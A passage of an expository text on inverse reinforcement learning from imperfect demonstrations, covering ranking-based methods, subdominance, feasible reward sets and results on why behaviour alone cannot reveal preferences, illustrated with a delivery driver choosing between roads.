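Here J(best) is the largest expected total of true reward that any policy can achieve, and J(demonstrations) is the average total for the demonstrations, so the left side is the room for improvement. The largest error of the learned reward in any state is e, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The term d measures how differently the learned policy and the truly best policy behave, as the largest difference between them in the discounted total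 of any one feature.

Suppose the true reward for a step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no total can exceed 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2, and the guarantee holds when the demonstrator falls short of the best by more than 2 + d. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.5 in even one state, the last term is 100, and the guarantee cannot apply to any demonstrator. A policy may still beat the demonstrations when the condition fails. But nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, so it is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it.

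The guarantee also concerns performance, not whether the method recovers the teacher's aim. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which a mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes arbitrarily close to the best policy, but the reward fitted to a ranking of the demonstrators still rates that policy below some alternative by a fixed amount. They also point out that ranking methods have no ranking to learn from when the demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different things. Ann and Bob, who each took 17 minutes to reach the customer by different roads, are an example.

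### SSRR: measuring how much harm the noise does

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, illustrate the problem with three attempts whose learned total rewards are r₁, r₂ and r₃, from best to worst. For a fixed gap between r₁ and r₃, the pairwise loss is lowest when r₂ lies exactly halfway. The loss therefore favours the same even spacing whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although an attempt with 1% noise is usually almost as good as one with none. A network that scores individual states need not reach the midpoint exactly, but the loss pushes it in that direction.

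Chen and colleagues measured the real relationship on five Atari games and five simulated robots. It usually followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, though the position and steepness of the fall varied by task. A fitted sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), first uses an existing form of inverse reinforcement learning to get a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy attempts with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. It then trains a new reward R to make each attempt's total match the curve, by minimising the average of

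(Σ R(s, a) − σ(η))²

The curve smooths out many of the rough reward's errors, though its overall shape still depends on that reward. The researchers also added noise while training the rough reward to make it more reliable in the unusual states that noisy policies reach. The table gives average true rewards.

| Simulated robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
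| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers trained five rewards and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a user who doesn't know the true reward could not do. The reason for the improvement also differed between tasks. On Hopper, better noisy attempts mattered much more than the curve. Both methods learned rewards that had almost no correlation with the true one when a clone generated the attempts, but the correlation was 0.88 for D-REX and 0.94 for SSRR when the improved procedure generated them. On Ant, the curve made the difference, since with the same improved attempts D-REX reached a correlation of only 0.20 and SSRR reached 0.97.

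With SSRR, a real robot arm also learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations, which the researchers gave by moving the arm by hand. The learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster, and the ball's downward acceleration, which they used to judge topspin, was 14% higher. Both figures cover only successful strokes, which made up 75% of the robot's attempts.

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), the same researchers described two problems with noise. How much the noise harms performance depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and random actions produce only some of the ways a task can go badly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. It also notes that a policy trained on a fixed learned reward can reach states that no demonstration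 contains, where the reward may be wrong.

### An aim that every demonstration respects

Suppose the depot has recordings of three drives along a street with pedestrians, at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. Someone ranks the faster drives higher. All three drivers pass one metre from the pedestrians, and nobody mentions this because everyone takes it for granted.

Let the learned reward for each moment be a × speed + b × distance, where training has to find a and b. For simplicity, let each piece of a drive last one moment. The difference in reward between the second drive and the first is

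a(20 − 10) + b(1 − 1) = 10a

The distance cancels in all three pairs. Training can reduce the loss by raising a, but b has no effect on the loss, so if b starts at zero, it stays there. The learned reward then doesn't depend on distance, and if a straighter line past the pedestrians lets the van go faster, the van may pass them at ten centimetres. The reward also keeps rising above 30 km/h, so driving at 60 would earn twice as much.

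A neural network would not solve this problem. It has been trained only on drives at a distance of one metre, so its output at ten centimetres depends on how it happens to generalise. Ten thousand more drives at one metre would not help, because a ranking carries information only about things that differ between the demonstrations, and every driver kept the same distance.

A clone would keep the metre, since it copies whatever the drivers did. Abbeel and Ng's method would too, provided someone had listed distance as a feature, because it matches the expert's average on every feature. T-REX can go faster than its teachers because it doesn't have to match their behaviour, but it loses this protection as a result. The guarantee above does not cover the van, because e is the largest error in any state, including states no driver would have entered.

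Brown, Goo and Niekum see an advantage in D-REX's ability to ignore a feature that is equally common at every noise level, since such a feature probably has no effect on the true reward. That is sensible for the colour of the houses. D-REX might also do better than T-REX at learning to keep away from pedestrians, because random steering would sometimes bring the van too close to them, and closeness would then go with a low rank. But noise can reveal only the aims that it disrupts. If drivers avoid a distant school street and random turns hardly ever lead there, the noisy drives will not show that avoiding it matters. A person could also add a fourth drive that passes pedestrians at half a metre and rank it last, but would first have to realise that distance needed teaching.

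Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, measured a harmless version of this failure. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, T-REX scored 199, compared with an average of 116 for demonstrations held back for testing. But it moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. The researchers also checked how often a policy was at least as good as a held-back demonstration on all their measures, which covered the position and speed of both cart and pole. T-REX achieved this only 4% as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. Nothing of value was lost, because the demonstrator was a partly trained program with no preference for keeping the cart still, but a person balancing the pole in a crowded room might have had that preference.

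### Knowing which features are good

Twelve years before T-REX, Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had found a way to beat an expert without a ranking. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but they also assume that the programmer knows each feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. After reversing the bad ones, every weight is zero or positive. The learner doesn't know how large the weights are, so it prepares for the worst:

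v = max over policies of min over weights of Σ wₖ · (μₖ(policy) − μₖ(expert))

Here μₖ is the expected discounted total of feature k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. This is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The value v cannot be negative, because the learner can get zero by matching the expert.

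Suppose an expert driver scores 0.6 on safety and 0.5 on speed. Policy A scores 0.8 and 0.6, while policy B scores 1.0 and 0.4. The opponent would put all the weight on speed in both cases, so A beats the expert by at least 0.1, while B could do worse than the expert by 0.1. The learner picks A, which is better than the expert however safety and speed are truly weighted.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It compares this policy with the expert's, shifts weight towards the features on which the policy did worst, and repeats. The result is a random choice among all the policies it found. If the programmer is unsure of a feature's sign, it is safest to include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, v is zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

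Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's cut it to 0.5 at the same speed. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. From its demonstrations, their method learned to drive at medium speed without doing either.

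The algorithm learned to drive the same way without an expert, so its improvement over the second expert probably came from the signs the programmers had given the features. In effect, the programmers had replaced that expert's aim with their own. The algorithm is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert only if the expert's real preferences agree with those signs, and this expert's did not.

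The method would partly protect the pedestrians. If the programmer lists distance from them as good, the opponent can put all the weight on it, so the learned policy cannot keep a smaller average distance than the drivers did. But this protects only the average, so a van could make up for one very close pass with several wide ones.

### Beating demonstrations on every measure

*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) sets the stricter goal of beating each demonstration instead of beating them on average. It describes each attempt by a list of costs, such as time taken and distance travelled. An attempt dominates a demonstration if none of its costs is higher. The attempt is then at least as good for anyone who wants low costs, however they weigh them, so different demonstrators can have different weights.

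No single policy may be able to dominate every demonstration, since the fastest trip and the most careful one may come from different drivers. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise how far the policy falls short. For each cost k, this subdominance is

max(0, αₖ · (fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1)

where fₖ is the amount of the cost and αₖ is a sensitivity that the method learns. One version adds up the results for all the costs, and another takes the largest. The 1 requires the learner to win by a margin, so that it is likely to beat new demonstrations too.

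Suppose the two quantities to minimise are travel time in minutes and closeness to pedestrians, measured in centimetres short of two metres. A driver takes 12 minutes and passes at one metre, a closeness of 100. The learner considers taking 8 minutes and passing at ten centimetres, a closeness of 190. With a sensitivity of 0.5 for time, the time term is max(0, 0.5 × (8 − 12) + 1), or zero. With a sensitivity of 0.1 for closeness, the closeness term is max(0, 0.1 × (190 − 100) + 1), or 10. The time saved cannot offset the close pass, because neither term can fall below zero. Passing at 1.1 metres would reduce the closeness term to zero as well.

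A poor demonstration stops affecting the training once the learner beats it by the margin, so the training comes to depend on the good ones. If only 20 of 100 demonstrations still affect it at the end, the learner should on average dominate at least 80% of new demonstrations by the same kind of people.

The researchers tested the method on recordings of 20 people, who each completed 300 tasks moving a computer cursor to a target. The costs were the squares of the cursor's distance from the target, its speed and its acceleration, summed over each movement and measured both along the line to the target and across it. On new tasks, the learned movements dominated 78% of the human ones. Movements learned by a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which models the demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, dominated 50%. Removing the slowest demonstrations from that method's training data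 raised this to 72% at best.

Shah and colleagues later used subdominance to train a policy by reinforcement learning without first estimating a reward. They argue that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, so a learner should aim for results that the demonstrator would accept. On the pole-balancing task, their method dominated held-back demonstrations about 2.6 times as often as a random demonstration did, and scored as high as T-REX. They also recorded amateurs landing a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The amateurs averaged 173 points, while the main version of their method scored 193, cloning −75 and T-REX −569.

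Both projects depend on which costs are listed. One of Shah and colleagues' variants learned its own costs from pairs of better and worse landings flown by a program. By the researchers' original measures, it dominated demonstrations more often than any other method did on this task, possibly because a craft that crashes early has little time to accumulate costs. Its true score was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. If closeness to pedestrians is missing from the list, a policy can dominate every driver on the listed costs and still pass pedestrians at ten centimetres.

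### When the teacher has fewer options than the learner

Comparing demonstrations is less useful when they all have the same defect, like the slow joystick demonstrations of Li and colleagues. Their method uses the goal as evidence instead. It assumes that the demonstrators reached the right goal, that they did as well as the joystick allowed, and that the robot can do everything they could and more.

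A network learns to estimate how close each state is to the goal. In a demonstration that lasts T steps, the state at step t is given a value of δ^(T − t), where δ is slightly below 1. If δ is 0.9, a state 20 steps from the end has a value of 0.12, a state 4 steps from the end has a value of 0.66, and the goal has a value of 1. The reward for a movement is the increase in this value.

Earlier methods of this kind trained the network to assign a value of zero to states the robot reached by itself. This kept the network from overestimating those states, but it also discouraged shortcuts. A robot that left the familiar path from a state valued at 0.12 would immediately lose reward, even if it was heading for a much better position.

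Li and colleagues fill in the missing values from both ends of the shortcut. They run the network several times with random parts switched off, and trust its estimate for a state if the results vary no more than they do for the least certain state in the demonstrations. When the robot passes from one trusted state to another, the method gives the states between them intermediate values. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the end and, four movements later, rejoins it 4 steps from the end. The state halfway along the shortcut then counts as 12 steps from the end and gets a value of 0.28, so the robot earns reward throughout the shortcut. Early in training, the method still sets most of these values to zero, and it relies on them more as the network improves.

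The intermediate values depend only on timing, not on what the robot passes. If the demonstrators moved the arm around an open laptop to avoid the risk of hitting it, a shortcut over the laptop could earn the same reward as one across an empty table.

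## Telling a mistake from a preference

The detour around the laptop could be clumsiness or care, and under a reward for progress, both count as wasted time. A learner meant to serve the demonstrator's aims has to tell them apart. A little arithmetic on the delivery driver's choice between two roads shows what that requires.

### One driver, three explanations

The busy road takes 10 minutes, the quiet one takes 12, and the driver takes the quiet one on 70% of trips. Let s be the value of quiet, measured as the number of extra minutes the driver would give up for it. If each minute costs one point, the quiet road is worth s − 2 points more than the busy one. The Boltzmann formula then gives odds of exp(β(s − 2)) in favour of the quiet road, so

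β · (s − 2) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

This is one equation with two unknowns. A driver with a β of 1 must value quiet at 2.85 minutes. A less reliable driver, with a β of 0.2, must value it at 6.2 minutes, because erratic choices reach 70% only if the preference is strong. The driver may also be wrong about how long the roads take. A driver who believes that both take 10 minutes thinks the quiet road takes no extra time, so the equation becomes β · s = 0.85. With a β of 1, this driver values quiet at only 0.85 minutes.

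| Explanation | Value of quiet | Better road if the quiet one takes 2 minutes longer | Better road if it takes 5 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| β of 1, knows the times | 2.85 minutes | quiet | busy |
| β of 0.2, knows the times | 6.2 minutes | quiet | quiet |
| β of 1, thinks the times are equal | 0.85 minutes | busy | busy |

All three explanations predict the same 70%, so ten thousand more trips on these roads would not show which is right. But what would help the driver depends on which is right. If the driver is wrong about the travel times, the most helpful program takes the busy road, which the driver chooses on fewer than half of trips.

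Trips with a different time difference help separate unreliability from preference. If roadworks sometimes make the quiet road 4 minutes slower than the busy one, and the driver then takes it on 40% of trips, this adds a second equation, β · (s − 4) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41. The two equations together give a β of 0.63 and an s of 3.35. However, varying the delay doesn't separate preference from a constant false belief, because a driver who always underestimates the extra time by two minutes would produce the same percentages with an s of only 1.35.

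The quantity s includes every difference between the two roads except time, so it could reflect a good bakery on the quiet road rather than safety. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, warns that the features in such a model always leave out something the expert cared about.

### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

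Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), but is assumed to know all of it, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

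Any reward R is still compatible with that policy, π, because a planner could ignore R and always produce π. Results like this, which show that no method can succeed without assumptions, are called "no free lunch" theorems. In practice, this means that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

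The usual response to such theorems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. But some absurd explanations are very short. In one, the driver wants nothing and follows π by rote. In another, the driver wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and does so perfectly. Given a program for π, either explanation takes only a few more lines. Every explanation must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much shorter than these.

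Reversing the signs gives another absurd explanation. A driver who loves delays and traffic, and reliably picks the least enjoyable option, behaves exactly like a sensible driver who dislikes both. The two descriptions are almost the same length, so we cannot choose between them by favoring the simpler one.

The last step of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, is that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it has to include the fact that thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may revise their own after hearing an argument.

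This step is the weakest part of the case. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to generate it. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program for it might well include something like goals and biases. Reasoning similar to this step's would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, which few physicists would accept. But the reversed driver does not depend on this step. Excluding that driver requires assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. The assumption is reasonable, but behaviour alone cannot confirm it. It also leaves many hybrids, such as a driver who wants nothing in half of all situations and wants only to follow π in the rest.

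Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier essay by considering what it takes to outperform a person. The essay poses an "easy goal inference problem", in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the driver takes the quiet road 70% of the time and is no better than the driver. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which accurate prediction does not reveal.

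All the methods that outperform their teachers therefore rely on an assumption about what counts as a mistake, even if it is unstated. Voting treats an unpopular choice as a mistake, while D-REX assumes that the teacher wanted whatever random noise disrupts. Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

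### Evidence that can break the tie

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational.

Their example is a hand of poker. A player has a full house, which only an opponent holding the last two tens can beat, and the opponent has been betting confidently. The player stays in. Someone who wants the money would do this because they think the opponent is unlikely to hold those two cards. Someone who wants to flatter the opponent by losing would do the same because they think the confident betting means the opponent does hold them. The two players have opposite rewards in this hand. An observer could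 tell which one they were watching if they could read the steps of the player's reasoning and knew what each step stood for. In practice, the observer would watch another hand, in which the player knew the opponent's cards, and assume that the player wanted the same thing in both hands.

Displaying the real travel times in the van is a good test for the driver. If the driver thought the roads were equally fast and values quiet at 0.85 minutes, the formula predicts that the quiet road's share will fall from 70% to 24%. A driver who already knew the times should keep choosing the quiet road 70% of the time. The test works if the display changes the driver's beliefs but not their preferences, and if the old choice has not become a habit.

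Asking the driver would be easier, but speech is behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to the answer. The answer is useful only if we assume that drivers mostly tell the truth and know their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. Still, most people would accept these assumptions for a question as simple as how long a road takes. The inference is still possible under the theorem, but some of the information has to come from outside the trip records.

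A robot can also ask for more informative demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot starts with unguided demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear and collects more. The method assumes that the person's goals stay the same, but it uses a different β for each feature in each round, because people are less reliable about features they are not thinking of. Such a robot could ask the drivers who all passed pedestrians at one metre for drives that show how much the distance matters. The designers still had to set the levels of reliability, which they did by tuning on simulated feedback.

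*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that people's preferences are easier to identify from their yes-or-no decisions when they are less certain of the facts. If drivers always knew whether a road was icy, most would make the same choice, however much they feared ice. But a driver who switches roads as soon as the chance of ice exceeds 10% must consider an icy drive nine times as bad as an unnecessary detour. The paper also gives conditions under which preferences can be identified even when people do not decide optimally.

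### How far a wrong model of the teacher misleads

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. If the learner assumes an optimal teacher, no departure from that assumption is guaranteed to be harmless. If it assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher, it still finds a reward with the correct optimal policies, provided that the teacher takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The driver who has the times wrong fails this condition by usually taking the worse road.

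To rank all policies correctly, the learner needs a teacher who really is Boltzmann-rational, but the learner can assume the wrong β. If it fits the penalty per minute as well as the value of quiet, using trips with different delays, the wrong β multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3.35 minutes in the roadworks example. In the two-road calculation, changing β moved the value of quiet from 2.85 minutes to 6.2 because the penalty was fixed at one point per minute.

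Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the other errors can get. On their scale, the distance between two rewards is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are as opposed as possible. They prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce errors arbitrarily close to 1.

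In the two-road example with a β of 1, a driver who values quiet at 2.01 minutes takes the quiet road on 50.25% of trips, and one who values it at 1.99 minutes takes it on 49.75%. They behave almost identically but rank the roads in opposite orders. Confusing them would make a driver worse off by only a hundredth of a minute per trip. The distance doesn't measure how much is at stake, so some of the errors that the theorem counts as total are trivial in the situation where the learner observed them, though they may matter more elsewhere.

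A wrong discount factor can do more serious damage. A discount factor of 0.98 makes a reward count 2% less for each step of delay. Suppose the driver's reward gains three terms: 980 points for entering a certain car park, minus 20 for each further step spent there, and minus 1,000 for leaving. A driver who enters and leaves on the next step gains 980 points, then loses 1,000 one step later, which counts as 980, so the terms cancel. They also cancel for longer stays, so a learner assuming a discount factor of 0.98 can't tell from behaviour whether the terms belong in the reward. But if the true factor is 0.99, the penalty for leaving counts as 990, and each one-step visit loses the driver 10 points. Larger terms can make the error as large as one likes, however close the two discount factors are.

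Skalse and Abate prove that a slight error in the discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily, can always push the distance between the inferred and true rewards to at least 0.5. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might help. For example, a learner that fits only how much the driver values quiet cannot add hidden bonuses to the reward. But the true reward must be among those that remain, and a programmer who leaves out the driver's real concern has excluded it.

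Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also start with a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a teacher who is almost identical to the learner's model of a teacher but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This teacher deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

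They then give a condition under which the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · error in the human model

The error in the human model is how much its predicted choice probabilities differ from the teacher's real ones, measured by average KL divergence. The number c measures how strongly the logarithms of the choice probabilities curve as the reward changes. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. The condition that c must be above zero rules out certain reversals. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

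Their experiments support this. In grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated pilots either misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In each case, a small error in the model of the human led to only a small error in the inferred reward.

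Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that treated them as skilled pilots could infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then blended it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot to produce increasingly accurate models of the players. More accurate models gave better estimates of the pad's position.

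Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the pad. The accurate human model also came from watching people do tasks whose goal the researchers knew. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that two rewards can be close in the sense Hong and colleagues use while ranking policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible, because improving the model of the teacher should steadily improve the estimate when a programmer has reduced an aim to one or two numbers and chosen the right ones, but a nearly correct model guarantees very little when the reward could be almost anything.

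### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to infer people's preferences and mistakes together. They modelled false beliefs and a form of temptation called hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd). With k equal to 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is worth $3.44 to them today and the $100 is worth $3.23. On the thirtieth day the preference reverses, and the person takes the $100.

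In their examples, someone walks through a small town looking for a meal. A "naive" walker, who does not foresee that temptation will reverse their preference, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If the learner assumed only random errors, both walks would look like bad planning.

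Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible walkers, with different tastes, beliefs, levels of noise and susceptibility to temptation, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh them by how likely each would be to take the observed path. When a walker heads towards the café but ends up with a doughnut, the program infers that the person is either very erratic, or naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. If the person valued the café much more, they would have resisted the doughnuts.

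In another example, the walker chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and this rises if one assumes from the start that people are rarely very erratic. This answer depends not only on the data but also on which biases the researchers included and how likely they considered each explanation beforehand.

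They compared the program's explanations with those of 120 people, who had first seen two walks suggesting that the walker liked the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation the best explanation of the naive walk and avoiding temptation the best explanation of the sophisticated one. The program therefore reasons somewhat as people do, but because the walkers were invented, the experiment could not show that either was right.

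More data of the same kind may not settle such cases. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally does not contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

Evans and colleagues wrote the biases into their program by hand. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. They describe a flexible planner that starts noisily rational and then adapts to fit systematically irrational behaviour. The starting point serves as a normative assumption because it steers the learner away from planners that follow rules by rote or choose the worst option. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group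 concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

*Human irrationality* found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the learner has the right model of the bias. For example, an optimal driver who always takes the quiet road reveals only that quiet is worth more than two minutes. A driver with a known β of 1 who takes that road 70% of the time reveals that quiet is worth 2.85 minutes, because how often the driver makes a mistake depends on how much they lose by it.

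Recent work looks for the source of the errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate people's habits of attention from their behaviour, building on evidence that people plan with a simplified picture of a task and that these habits affect what it includes. A driver who never looks at the clock and a driver who doesn't mind being late may take the same road, but only the first would benefit from a reminder. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier models of people's errors assume people's behaviour stays fixed. If a driver is still discovering how long the roads take, a model that pools trips from the first and tenth months will wrongly treat the change in the driver's knowledge as noise.

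### Estimating each teacher's skill

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each teacher is, as in the Lichess endgame experiment described earlier. In inverse reinforcement learning, this usually means fitting a separate β for each teacher and a single shared reward. Teachers with a high β then have more influence on the reward.

The shared reward is a strong assumption. Suppose a second driver takes the quiet road on 95% of trips, which gives log odds of 2.94, compared with 0.85 for the first driver. Two explanations fit these records equally well. If both drivers value quiet equally, the second is about 3.5 times as reliable. If both have a β of 1, they are equally reliable and the second values quiet more, at 4.94 minutes compared with 2.85.

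A method that assumes a shared reward can therefore mistake disagreement for incompetence. A third driver, who values quiet at exactly two minutes, is indifferent between the roads and takes each half the time. If the method estimates that quiet is worth more than two minutes to everyone, it can fit this driver's choices only with a β of zero, which means choosing at random. It will then give those choices no weight, although they are sensible.

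Trips with different delays can correct this mistake, because the indifferent driver will respond to a longer delay and a driver who chooses at random will not. They would not distinguish a constant false belief from a preference, because both shift a driver's choices in the same way. Skill estimation works best where people agree on the goal, as in chess, and where the teachers make different mistakes.

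### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

Kim and colleagues' method, from May 2026, requires only an upper limit on how far each teacher falls short of the best possible behaviour, not a model of the teachers' mistakes. It keeps every reward under which no teacher exceeds their limit. The researchers call these rewards the feasible reward set.

Suppose quiet is worth s minutes to the driver who takes the quiet road on 70% of trips. If s is more than 2, the driver's mistakes are the 30% of trips on the busy road, and the driver loses an average of 0.3 · (s − 2) minutes per trip. If s is less than 2, the mistakes are the other 70%, and the average loss is 0.7 · (2 − s). Assuming that the driver loses at most 0.6 minutes per trip on average therefore limits s to between 1.14 and 4. If a colleague with the same preferences takes the quiet road on 90% of trips and loses at most 0.1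 minutes per trip on average, s must be between 1.89 and 3. This narrower range satisfies both drivers' limits.

This calculation has no β and applies whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Adding teachers can only narrow the range, but the range still includes values above and below two minutes, so it doesn't determine which road is better.

In general, Kim and colleagues describe behaviour by a list d of how often a teacher takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A reward r is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and r · d is the average reward the teacher collects. The shortfall of d under r is

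SubOpt(r, d) = (largest value of r · d′ over all possible behaviour d′) − r · d

The feasible reward set contains every reward r for which SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for each teacher k, where dₖ is the teacher's behaviour and εₖ is the declared limit on its shortfall. The quality of the set depends on its gap, which is the largest shortfall of the truly best behaviour d* under any reward in the set. If the gap is zero, every reward in the set makes d* optimal.

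Two theorems limit the gap, both on the assumption that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. According to the first, the gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for any blend of the teachers' behaviour d with the corresponding blend of their limits ε. The first term adds up the differences between the blend and the best behaviour. The blend's own shortfall is at most ε under any reward in the set, and replacing the blend with d* can change the reward collected by no more than the first term. The theorem is useful when the teachers come close to the best behaviour, at least collectively.

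The second theorem does not need a nearly optimal teacher. Call a reward bad if d* falls short by more than δ under it. For each bad reward r̃, the theorem requires a reward r′ that makes d* optimal and a teacher k who meets two conditions. Under r′, the teacher's shortfall must be within δ of the declared limit εₖ, and the teacher must trail d* by more under r̃ than under r′. The teacher's shortfall under r̃ is then the shortfall of d*, which is more than δ, plus the amount by which the teacher trails d*, which is more than εₖ − δ. The total exceeds εₖ, so the set excludes r̃. Since this is true of every bad reward, the gap is at most δ.

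A finite number of poor teachers can be enough if they are poor in different ways and the limits are nearly exact.

Even a gap of zero does not identify what the teachers want. For instance, a reward that is equal everywhere always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the average teacher from a policy known to be much worse, such as random behaviour.

The tests used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the trip to a goal. In one test, each new teacher knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each teacher knew only one portal, a different one each time. The table compares the method with a standard one that assumes Boltzmann-rational teachers. It shows how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

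| Teachers | Method | One teacher | Twenty teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Boltzmann | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Boltzmann | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The teachers who each know only one portal are a hard case for most of the earlier methods. At any portal, 19 of the 20 make the same mistake, so a majority vote would repeat it, and there is no ranking to learn from. The feasible-set method still recovered a reward under which the best behaviour was nearly optimal. It used the same limit of 0.1 for every teacher, so it did not need a separate estimate for each one in this test.

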